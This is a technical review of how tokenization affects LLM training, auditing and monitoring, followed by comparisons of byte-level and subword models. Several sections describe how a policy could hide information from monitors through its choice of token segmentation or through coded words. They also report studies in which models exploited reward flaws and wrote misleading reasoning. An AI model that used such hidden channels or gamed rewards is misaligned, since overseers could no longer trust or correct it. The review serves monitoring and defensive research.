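Detection is easier with a policy than with a provider, because a developer who keeps the sampled token IDs has the true segmentation, while a user sees only what the provider reports. Chatzi and colleagues found that models also produce non-canonical tokens when the provider reports honestly, so an outside auditor needs statistics to detect misreporting.

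Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed such an audit. For each response, the auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text. The evidence E is the reported number minus this estimate. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each response:

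new score = old score × (1 + λE).

The weight λ is a small positive number, 0.07 for the Llama model in the experiments. With an honest provider, E averages zero and the expected score stays at 1. A score that is never negative and has an expected value of 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, so the auditor can flag a provider when its score passes 20. If a provider added one token to each response and the estimates were perfect, the score would grow by 7% each time and pass 20 after 45 responses. With three extra tokens per response, it would pass 20 after 16 responses.

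In simulations, the audit detected dishonest providers within about 70 responses. It flagged no honest providers in 150 audits of each of three models.

This audit would miss a policy's drift toward longer segmentations if it were applied unchanged. It compares the reported number of tokens with the number expected from the current model, and both would rise as the policy drifted. A developer would have to calculate the expected number with a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The score would then rise if the policy had begun to use more tokens than that copy for the same text.

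## What monitors that read text can miss

Decoding a rollout into text discards how it was split into tokens. For example, "nobody" can be written as one token or as "no" + "body" (*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, 2025), and even a very capable monitor that receives only text cannot tell which the policy wrote.

The choice of how to split a word into tokens could carry information that is lost when the tokens are decoded into text. A word with two possible segmentations can hold one bit, so ten such words can encode any of 1,024 messages, enough for any three-digit number. In principle, a policy could store an intermediate result this way in a harmless paragraph and use it later, because it conditions on its own token IDs.

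Research on steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking content, treats segmentation mainly as a source of errors. The sender hides the message in its choice of tokens, but the recipient gets text and has to tokenize it again. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) reports that this occasionally corrupts the message and that researchers have developed several methods to prevent it. A model that receives only a policy's text would also have to retokenize it, so the policy could not use segmentation to signal to that model. Only the policy itself always receives the original segmentation, at least until the response ends.

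Decoding can also alter the text. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) reports a test in which ordinary passages were tokenized, decoded and tokenized again. With a Llama tokenizer, 7.81% of token positions changed in Wikipedia articles and 0.02% in a collection of instructions. Lossless decoding would have restored every token, because the original tokens were canonical. The likely cause is decoding software that cleans up spaces around punctuation. Developers should turn this cleanup off if they want a monitor to receive exactly what the policy wrote.

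### Text, token IDs and activations

A monitor could also receive the token IDs or the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer.

| Input to the monitor | What it adds | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Text | wording, language switches, stated intentions | segmentation; anything the policy did not write |
| Token IDs | the exact segmentation | what a split is for; anything the policy did not write |
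| Activations | possible traces of unwritten influences | anything the monitor cannot interpret |

Token IDs are the most useful record to store, provided the developer also keeps the model version that produced them. The developer can decode the IDs to get the text, and rerun the model on them to reproduce the activations, apart from small numerical differences. Stored text is not enough to reproduce the activations reliably, because re-encoding it may produce different tokens.

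Monitoring activations matters because some influences never appear in the text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model's answer. A monitor that read only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Reading token IDs would not obviously help with these, since nothing suggests that the way the text was split into tokens contained the missing acknowledgement.

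### Checks on the token IDs

Comparing the sampled token IDs with those produced by re-encoding the text can reveal drift during training and is also useful for monitoring. The number of changed tokens per 1,000 is a better measure than the share of affected responses, because that share rises with response length. A low average could still hide a pattern, so it also helps to check whether particular token splits occur mostly before particular answers or in high-scoring rollouts.

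A more direct check is to remove the original segmentation and see whether the policy's answers change. The developer stops a rollout before its final answer, then samples many answers from the original token IDs and many from the re-encoded text. If the two sets of answers differ by more than chance, the segmentation affected them.

Developers can also re-encode text before the policy uses it again, for example between the steps of an agent's task. This erases any information in the earlier segmentation. Re-encoding does not help within a single uninterrupted response, where only a sampler that blocks non-canonical tokens would.

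The advice for accurate training can make monitoring harder. Engineers recommend carrying sampled token IDs through a whole task so that the update matches what the policy did. But if the segmentation carries something useful to the policy, this practice also preserves that segmentation from one step to the next and lets training reinforce it. This is an inference from how the pipelines work, and no experiment has measured this effect.

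A developer could partly avoid this conflict by re-encoding the history before each step, recording the canonical tokens as the context the policy received, and keeping the sampled IDs for the response it then wrote. Each update would still be accurate, but the rollout would split into separate training sequences wherever the tokens changed, which would add computation.

### Why written reasoning can be monitored at all

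The case for monitoring rests on a property of the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with contributors from several leading AI companies, that information can pass from a transformer's later layers back to its earlier ones only through the text it writes. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written reasoning, or chain of thought. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to, though training could change this.

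Strictly, the information passes through sampled tokens, including how they segment the text. The argument establishes that hard reasoning leaves something in the token sequence. Korbak and colleagues base the separate claim that people can read it on the habits of language that models learn in pretraining. Those habits also favour canonical tokens.

They describe four ways a model's reasoning could become less readable. Large amounts of reinforcement learning could move the reasoning away from ordinary language, because a reward for correct answers doesn't require legible steps. Developers could reward reasoning that looks acceptable, which might teach a model to hide its motives. Training on final answers could have a similar effect indirectly, since the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer. New architectures could also let models do more of their reasoning internally. Splitting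 text into tokens in an unusual way would be an example of the first, except that the text would look unchanged.

### Measuring what reasoning reveals

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much reasoning can help a monitor predict some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property, given the prompt, they prove that

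gain in an ideal monitor's accuracy ≤ √(2I).

With I = 0.005, for instance, the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Monitoring requires informative reasoning, but that is not sufficient, because a practical monitor may misread the reasoning (the "information gap") or misjudge the output it expects (the "elicitation error").

The study does not consider segmentation, but its framework can include it. Suppose half of a policy's programs cheat, and the policy writes the same paragraph before every program. It writes "nobody" as one token before honest programs and as "no" + "body" before cheating ones. The token IDs then carry one bit of information about cheating, while the text carries none. A monitor with the IDs could be right every time, but a monitor with only the text would be right half the time.

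Anwar, Bakker and colleagues show that one way to eliminate the information gap is to use a copy of the policy as the monitor, since it interprets the reasoning just as the policy does. That holds only if the copy receives the same tokens. If it receives re-encoded text, it gets "nobody" as one token in both cases of the example above and can't tell them apart any better than any other reader could.

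Their main proposal is an extra reward for reasoning that predicts the output. For each response, the reward is based on

log(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that output given each reasoning in the group).

If an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the group, the difference between the logarithms is log 4, or about 1.39. The method then adjusts this difference for output length and caps it.

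The researchers gave models tasks with an exploitable flaw, such as programming problems in which the reward depended on only two tests that the model could read. On the mathematics and formal-proof tasks, the models' reasoning became misleading even when nothing in training penalized honesty about the exploit. Rewarding the models for satisfying a monitor made their reasoning more misleading on all three tasks. When the researchers added the new reward, exploitation disappeared on the programming task, never emerged in mathematics, and decreased but did not disappear in formal proof.

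A judge model also rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how completely the reasoning explained the answer. On the programming task, legibility was about 4 under every reward. Coverage was 0.81 with the task reward alone, 1.67 with the monitor's reward added and 2.60 with both additions. So reasoning can be easy to read and still leave out most of what a monitor needs.

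The proposed reward might also affect how the policy splits its reasoning into tokens. The reward uses the policy's own probabilities, so a split that predicted the output would earn as much as a sentence that did. Calculating the reward on re-encoded reasoning would remove this incentive. This is also an inference that nobody has tested.

### A measure of hidden information

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measure hidden information by its usefulness. Earlier methods look for text that departs from a known sample of innocent text, but for a model's reasoning no such sample exists. The new measure compares two readers, a Receiver who may know the code and a trusted Sentinel who does not:

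steganographic gap = 1 − (Sentinel's gain from the reasoning / Receiver's gain from the reasoning).

In one experiment, a model tracked a series of coin flips and learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy in predicting the coin's final side by 50 percentage points. A version of the model that had not learned the code gained only about 15 points, so about 70% of the gain depended on knowing the code.

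A Sentinel with more time to think often worked out the code, and the gap shrank. Extra thinking would not help against a code hidden in how the text is split into tokens, because a Sentinel that sees only the text would have nothing to decipher.

The measure would suit a test of segmentation. The same policy could play both roles, reading the sampled IDs as Receiver and the re-encoded text as Sentinel. But a positive gap would not prove concealment. If the policy had regrouped the digits of a number to make addition easier, re-encoding would undo the regrouping and lower its accuracy, even though it had hidden nothing. The result also depends on the chosen task, so a test based on the final answer could miss a split that affects something else or takes effect only later.

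### No direct test of segmentation

Four searches of the research literature found no experiment that tests whether segmentation can mislead a monitor, so the concern rests on argument. Two studies support parts of it. Wang and colleagues trained models to split text into many small tokens without changing the text itself, and Ghosh and Jyothi found that models respond differently to different segmentations of the same text. Neither study showed a model storing information in how it splits text and retrieving it later.

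Evidence on related abilities makes this seem unlikely in recent models. Karpov (2026) found in *NEST* that the frontier models in the study could not reason and conceal that reasoning at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports no sign that a newer model could hide the reasoning a task requires inside ordinary, unrelated text. Both results concern messages hidden in the text. A code in the segmentation might be easier in one respect, since it would not constrain the wording, but the policy would have to control token boundaries, which it rarely has to track in training.

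Models are quickly getting better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low control across frontier models. By September, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9% of the time when that reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could alternate capital and small letters throughout a calculation, or describe a sunlit desk while answering a history question. Researchers could run a similar test by telling a model to write certain words in unusual tokens and counting its successes from the token IDs.

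### Odd-looking and missing reasoning

Reasoning that looks odd is a larger practical problem than segmentation, because it already occurs in frontier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites reasoning that departs from standard English and uses words in unnatural ways. When OpenAI published excerpts from its agents' reasoning in a report on misbehaviour, it added plain-language interpretations, presumably because readers would struggle with the originals. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues reproduce a strangely worded passage from OpenAI's o3 and note that it could be a harmless habit or a code.

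Mixed languages are easier to handle. A monitoring model that knows the languages can follow the reasoning, although a human reviewer may need a translation. In both cases, the reader can at least see from the text that something is unusual, which isn't true of a split word.

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish a legibility score for each model, along with tests of whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation. One such test rewords the reasoning and checks whether performance drops. Rewording also changes the tokens, so a drop could come from either the wording or the segmentation. Re-encoding the original text as different tokens first, without rewording it, would separate the two. Outside evaluators could do this only if the access that Davies and Bearman propose included token IDs.

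Missing reasoning appears to be an even bigger problem. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than its predecessor's, mostly because it was shorter and often left out or weakened the relevant evidence. In several tests, but not all, the difference largely disappeared when the reasoning was equally long. Monitors that also received the model's actions were much better at catching deliberate sabotage. The model almost never evaded one sensitive monitor of this kind, although OpenAI's production system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority.

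A model's written reasoning can omit an important influence on its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to answer correctly. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied difficult medical diagnoses that a model almost never got right without written reasoning. They removed one fact about the patient at a time and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. If removing a fact lowers the success rate from 50% to 40%, for example, that fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned its effect.

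This weakens the argument from necessity, because a model may need to write out one part of a problem but not mention something else that influences its answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring written reasoning will become harder as models grow more capable, partly because they can do more without it. Token IDs would not reveal what a model never wrote, so a developer with limited resources has more to gain from monitoring actions and developing methods that use activations than from searching for codes in the segmentation.

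## Comparisons of byte-level and subword models

A subword vocabulary contains overlapping items, such as "T", "he" and "The", so one text can have many segmentations. A byte-level model reads and writes single bytes, so its vocabulary has no overlapping items, only the 256 possible byte values and perhaps a few special markers.

Nearly all text is in UTF-8, which encodes each character as a fixed sequence of one to four bytes and forbids longer codes for the same character. "The" is always 84, 104, 101. A byte-level model has no tokens that combine bytes, so it can write the word in only one way. In the notation used earlier, z = E(D(z)) for every byte sequence z that forms valid text.

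The drawback of byte-level models is that they must process longer sequences. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token on educational web pages with Llama 3's tokenizer. An ordinary transformer that reads bytes therefore processes 4.75 times as many positions for the same text, and its attention layers, which compare each position with all earlier ones, make about 23 times as many comparisons.

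### Grouping bytes into chunks

Many byte-level designs avoid most of this extra computation by shortening the sequence inside the model. A small network combines the bytes into chunks, a large network processes the chunks, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. The designs differ mainly in how they choose the chunk boundaries.

The simplest chunks have a fixed length. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) uses chunks of four bytes, so one extra letter near the start of a text moves every later boundary. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) starts a new chunk after each space, so the chunks are words.

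The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict. For example, it continues the chunk after "Shakespea", where the next letter is nearly certain, and starts a new one at the following word, whose first letter is harder to predict. Unpredictable passages therefore get more of the large network's computation. According to *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026), this rule can become unstable on very repetitive text, such as multiple-choice questions.

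Another design, H-Net, learns its boundaries during training. A component called the router compares the model's internal states at neighbouring bytes and computes

p = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

A new chunk starts when p exceeds 0.5, which happens when the similarity is negative. A similarity of 0.8 gives p = 0.1 and no boundary, while −0.4 gives p = 0.7 and a boundary. A training penalty keeps the average chunk near a chosen length, such as six bytes.

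### What happens to the three gaps

A plain byte-level model has no alternative segmentations, so a trainer that receives only text can recover the exact bytes the policy sampled, and a developer does not need canonical generation. The one exception is invalid output, such as the first byte of a three-byte character without the rest. Some decoding software silently drops such fragments, so different byte sequences can produce the same text. Software that reports an error or prints a replacement symbol makes the problem visible.

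Chunking can reintroduce segmentation inside a byte-level model. With fixed-length chunks, the text alone determines the boundaries. In H-Net, the boundaries also depend on the model's parameters, so training can change them, but a policy cannot choose them independently of the text it writes.

In the models from *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, by Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), the policy chooses where chunks end. The router needs the next byte to decide whether a chunk ends at the current one, but that byte does not exist yet during generation, so the model samples a boundary mark along with each byte, from 512 combinations of byte and mark. The model can therefore generate "The" in 2³ = 8 ways that look the same as text. If that text is later used in a prompt, the router sets the boundaries itself and may place them elsewhere, which amounts to token drift. To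 update on what the policy did, a trainer would have to store the marks as well as the bytes. Bao and colleagues did not measure how often the two sets of boundaries disagree.

Byte-level models have far fewer barely trained vocabulary items than subword models. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a sequence of 17 ordinary letters, so a byte-level model may have learned nothing about the name but has a well-trained vector for each letter. However, 13 of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8. The values 192 and 193 could only begin a longer-than-necessary encoding of an ASCII character, which UTF-8 forbids, and no Unicode character has a number high enough to need 245 to 255. Ordinary text never trains the vectors for these values, but it cannot pass the values to a reward model either. Neitemeier and colleagues use some of these values as special markers, so those values have a meaning and get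 some training.

Some byte-level models, including those in *Byte Language Models* by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), also learn vectors for short runs of bytes, so rare runs could again have poorly trained vectors.

Byte counts also differ between languages, but in a different pattern from token counts. A basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Devanagari character takes three. The English "hello" therefore takes 5 bytes, while the Hindi greeting "नमस्ते", which has six Unicode characters, takes 18, a premium of 3.6 for this one greeting. In the surveys of GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hindi's token premium over longer texts was between 1.5 and 1.7. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) used parallel translations to compare byte and token counts for four other languages.

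| Language | Premium in bytes | GPT-4o's tokenizer | Qwen3's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Turkish | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| Italian | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.64 |
| Farsi | 1.72 | 1.55 | 2.63 |

Chinese characters also take three bytes each, but one character often does the work of several letters.

A length penalty on bytes would create new shortcuts. A policy could save bytes by leaving out accents or by writing Hindi in Latin letters, where "namaste" takes only 7 bytes. A reader would notice either change. A penalty on the number of chunks would be riskier in a model that samples its own boundary marks, because the policy could reduce the count without changing the text.

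### Robustness to typos and formatting

Bao and colleagues converted Llama-3.2-3B into a byte-level model by distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce an existing one's predictions. In the first stage the new model learned to read bytes while still writing tokens, and in the second it learned to write bytes too. They tested the models on HellaSwag, a benchmark with four possible endings for each passage, after adding noise such as spaces between letters, repeated characters or random capitals. Their robustness score is

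100 × (accuracy with noise − 25%) / (accuracy without noise − 25%),

where 25% is the accuracy of guessing.

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Score before fine-tuning on noisy text | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Subword | 59.68 | 68.72 |
| Reads bytes, writes tokens | 59.06 | 69.93 |
| Reads and writes bytes | 48.46 | 69.00 |

The model with the best score still writes tokens, so if used as a policy, it would keep the segmentation gap in its output. Its lead over the subword model is small and comes from one type of noise. When spaces were inserted between letters, it answered 56.1% of questions correctly, compared with 46.6% for the subword model. On the other four types, it averaged 59.7% and the subword model 59.9%.

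Reading bytes gave no overall advantage before the fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the router had learned to end a chunk just before each space, so spaces between letters made it cut after every letter. Penalizing such boundaries made accuracy fall less under noise but reduced accuracy on clean text from 72.9% to 58.5%.

In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models on program code and found a larger benefit. They trained the models from scratch with about the same amount of compute. They trained a tokenizer-based model, a byte-level model, and two "proxy" models on a mixture of 90% compressed examples and 10% bytes. The compressed examples were either ordinary tokens or the output of a small neural compressor. After training, the proxy models worked on bytes alone.

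The test used the HumanEval programming problems with changes to the function names, formatting, syntax or problem description. For each kind of change, a model had to solve all five altered versions of a problem to get credit. The results are for models with seven billion parameters.

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, altered | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer-based | 32.9% | 14.9% | 45% |
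| Byte-level | 26.2% | 18.7% | 71% |
| Proxy, trained mostly on tokens | 32.9% | 19.1% | 58% |
| Proxy, trained mostly on neural compression | 30.5% | 19.8% | 65% |

The byte-level model did worse than the tokenizer-based model on the original problems but better on the altered ones. Formatting changes, such as different indentation, caused the largest differences. The token-based proxy matched the tokenizer-based model on the original problems and was about as robust as the byte-level model. But its vocabulary still contains the tokens from training, so a developer who wanted to rule out alternative segmentations would have to block those tokens.

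Results on ordinary prose are similar. Neitemeier and colleagues scrambled, replaced or deleted 10% of the letters in each word, or put the whole prompt in capitals. Their model was more robust than a subword model with the same compute budget, and capitals lowered the subword model's accuracy by three times as much. Dang and colleagues tested an H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters on noisy HellaSwag questions. It scored 31.6%, compared with 27.7% for a slightly larger subword model trained on the same dataset. Without noise, the scores were 54.9% and 49.0%, so the noise removed most of both models' advantage over guessing.

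### How much subword tokenizers differ

A comparison with a single subword model can mislead, because subword tokenizers also differ considerably in robustness. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, shared starting values and the same source of training text, but different tokenizers. Thirteen used subwords, and one used the plain byte encoding from ByT5, an earlier model. They tested the models on simple questions, mostly in five languages, with changes such as typos, added accent marks or text typed on the wrong keyboard.

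On the altered questions, the models lost an average of 17% to 27% of their original accuracy. The byte-level model lost 22%, the same as three of the subword models. The most robust model used TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer with an English-only vocabulary of just 32,000 items. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it does well because it splits a word the same way whether or not the word is capitalized or follows a space. If they are right, a developer could gain much of the robustness of bytes by choosing a more consistent tokenizer. They also recommend research on training with varied segmentation, the method Steger and colleagues used.

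TokenMonster and the byte-level model had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, at 76% and 80%, compared with an average of 84%. The byte-level model's lower accuracy may be partly because it trained on less text. All 14 models trained on the same number of tokens, but that was 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and between 216 and 477 gigabytes for the others. More parameters helped only a little. With Llama's tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion.

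### Costs in compute and accuracy

Gigant and colleagues used a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters to investigate why subword models train more efficiently. For the first 50,000 steps, they summed the vectors of each group of four bytes, so the model read four times as much text. They then switched to single bytes, and the model soon overtook one trained on single bytes throughout. A large part of the subword advantage therefore comes from reading more text for the same compute.

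Token boundaries also contain useful information. Marking where each token starts improved the byte-level model even after the researchers removed the marks. Marking where each token ends helped only while the marks were present, because they reveal information about what comes next. For example, a space can only follow the end of a token.

In the latest comparisons, whether plain bytes or subwords do better depends on what the researchers hold equal. Wang and colleagues found in October 2026 that byte-level models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than those with the same training compute. At three billion parameters, the byte-level model scored 99.9% on a test of word manipulation and the subword model 80.8%. The byte-level models also had two additional training aids, so the models differed in more than the unit of text. Passing each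 text through a subword model's layers four times closed most of the gap in prediction, which suggests that much of the benefit of bytes comes from the extra computation.

Maliyawala and Lisal instead trained two models with about 350 million parameters on the same ten billion bytes in the same order. The subword model needed 0.916 bits to predict each byte and the byte-level model needed 0.963, a difference of about 5%. The gap shrank from 0.113 bits after two billion bytes to 0.048 at the end, so it might have narrowed further with more training. They ran each model only once.

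Their study also shows that passage length can distort such a comparison. On code, the subword model scored 0.600 bits per byte, better than the byte-level model's 0.656. When they tested the subword model on passages longer than those it had trained on, its score worsened to 0.843, which made the byte-level model appear better.

At moderate sizes, models that group bytes now perform nearly as well as subword models. Neitemeier and colleagues grouped bytes into words, and their models performed about as well as subword models with equal compute. In their data, 1,000 tokens corresponded to about 690 words. With the compute a subword model uses to run seven billion parameters 1,000 times, the word-based model can run 9.2 billion parameters 690 times and have some compute left for reading and writing the letters. When the researchers continued training on German, the subword model, whose tokenizer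 did not suit the language, needed almost twice as much compute per document as the word-based model.

Training on compressed text becomes more effective as models grow. On a stricter version of HumanEval, Zheng and colleagues' token-based proxy model solved 12.2% of problems at half a billion parameters, while the tokenizer-based model solved 17.7%. At 14 billion parameters, the proxy model solved 30.5%, the tokenizer-based model 29.3%, and the plain byte-level model 24.4%.

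Converting an existing model takes less compute than training a new one but can damage its reasoning. Bao and colleagues converted Qwen3-4B to write bytes. After 125 billion bytes of training, the converted model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks was only 2.2 points below the original's. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, which that average excludes, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 53.5%. Such a loss would matter for reinforcement learning, which often uses mathematics problems.

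Writing one byte at a time also takes many steps. Speculative decoding reduces the delay by letting a small model draft several bytes or subwords, which the main model then checks together. Wang and colleagues report that a byte-level model accepted 3.4 times as many drafted items as a subword model, which is a similar amount of text because a subword contains about four bytes. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) still names sequence length as the remaining challenge for byte-level models. Designs that group bytes or learn from compressed text are becoming more efficient, but all these comparisons used models with at most 14 billion parameters.

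### What a reward could still exploit

Testing a reward model on typos and formatting changes is a poor substitute for testing it against a policy optimized for reward. The reward model could handle every typo in these tests and still overrate one odd phrase that a policy happened to write.

Bao and colleagues came closer to policy training when they trained a converted model on its own responses. But the model was trained to imitate another model's predictions, not to raise a score, and it still generated tokens. The 14 *TokSuite* models would be a good basis for a direct test. Researchers could turn each into a reward model using the same ratings, train a policy against each reward model, and have an independent judge grade the policies' answers. If the byte-level reward model's scores stayed closer to the judge's grades than the subword models' scores did, that would be evidence that bytes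 make reward hacking harder.

Look-alike characters remain a problem for byte-level models. The Latin letter "a" is the single byte 97, while the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is the pair 208, 176. The two ways of storing an accented letter also use different bytes. A reward model could score such versions differently even though a human monitor could not tell them apart.

In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, the byte-level model lost 6% of its accuracy when letters were replaced with look-alikes, compared with an average of 11% across all 14 models. It lost 53% when letters appeared in special Unicode styles, such as circled letters, the same as the average. The model with the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual model, lost only 11% on styled letters because this tokenizer first converts styled characters to ordinary ones. A byte-level reward model could apply the same conversion,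 as the text route in STAR-GRPO's paired scoring does. But the conversion removes some real distinctions, such as the one between "²" and "2", and it leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged, so text that mixes alphabets needs a separate check.

The interface between policy and reward model can also still be faulty, because byte-level models do not all number bytes the same way. "A" is byte 65, but the models of Zheng and colleagues reserve the first 64 IDs for markers, so its ID there is 129. If a pipeline passed these IDs unchanged to a model with ordinary numbering, the text would be as scrambled as in Tian and colleagues' experiment.

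Byte-level input also would not help a reward model that misjudges meaning. The reward models that overrated gibberish and the judge that overrated superficial medical answers all received ordinary text, and a byte-level model could make the same mistakes.
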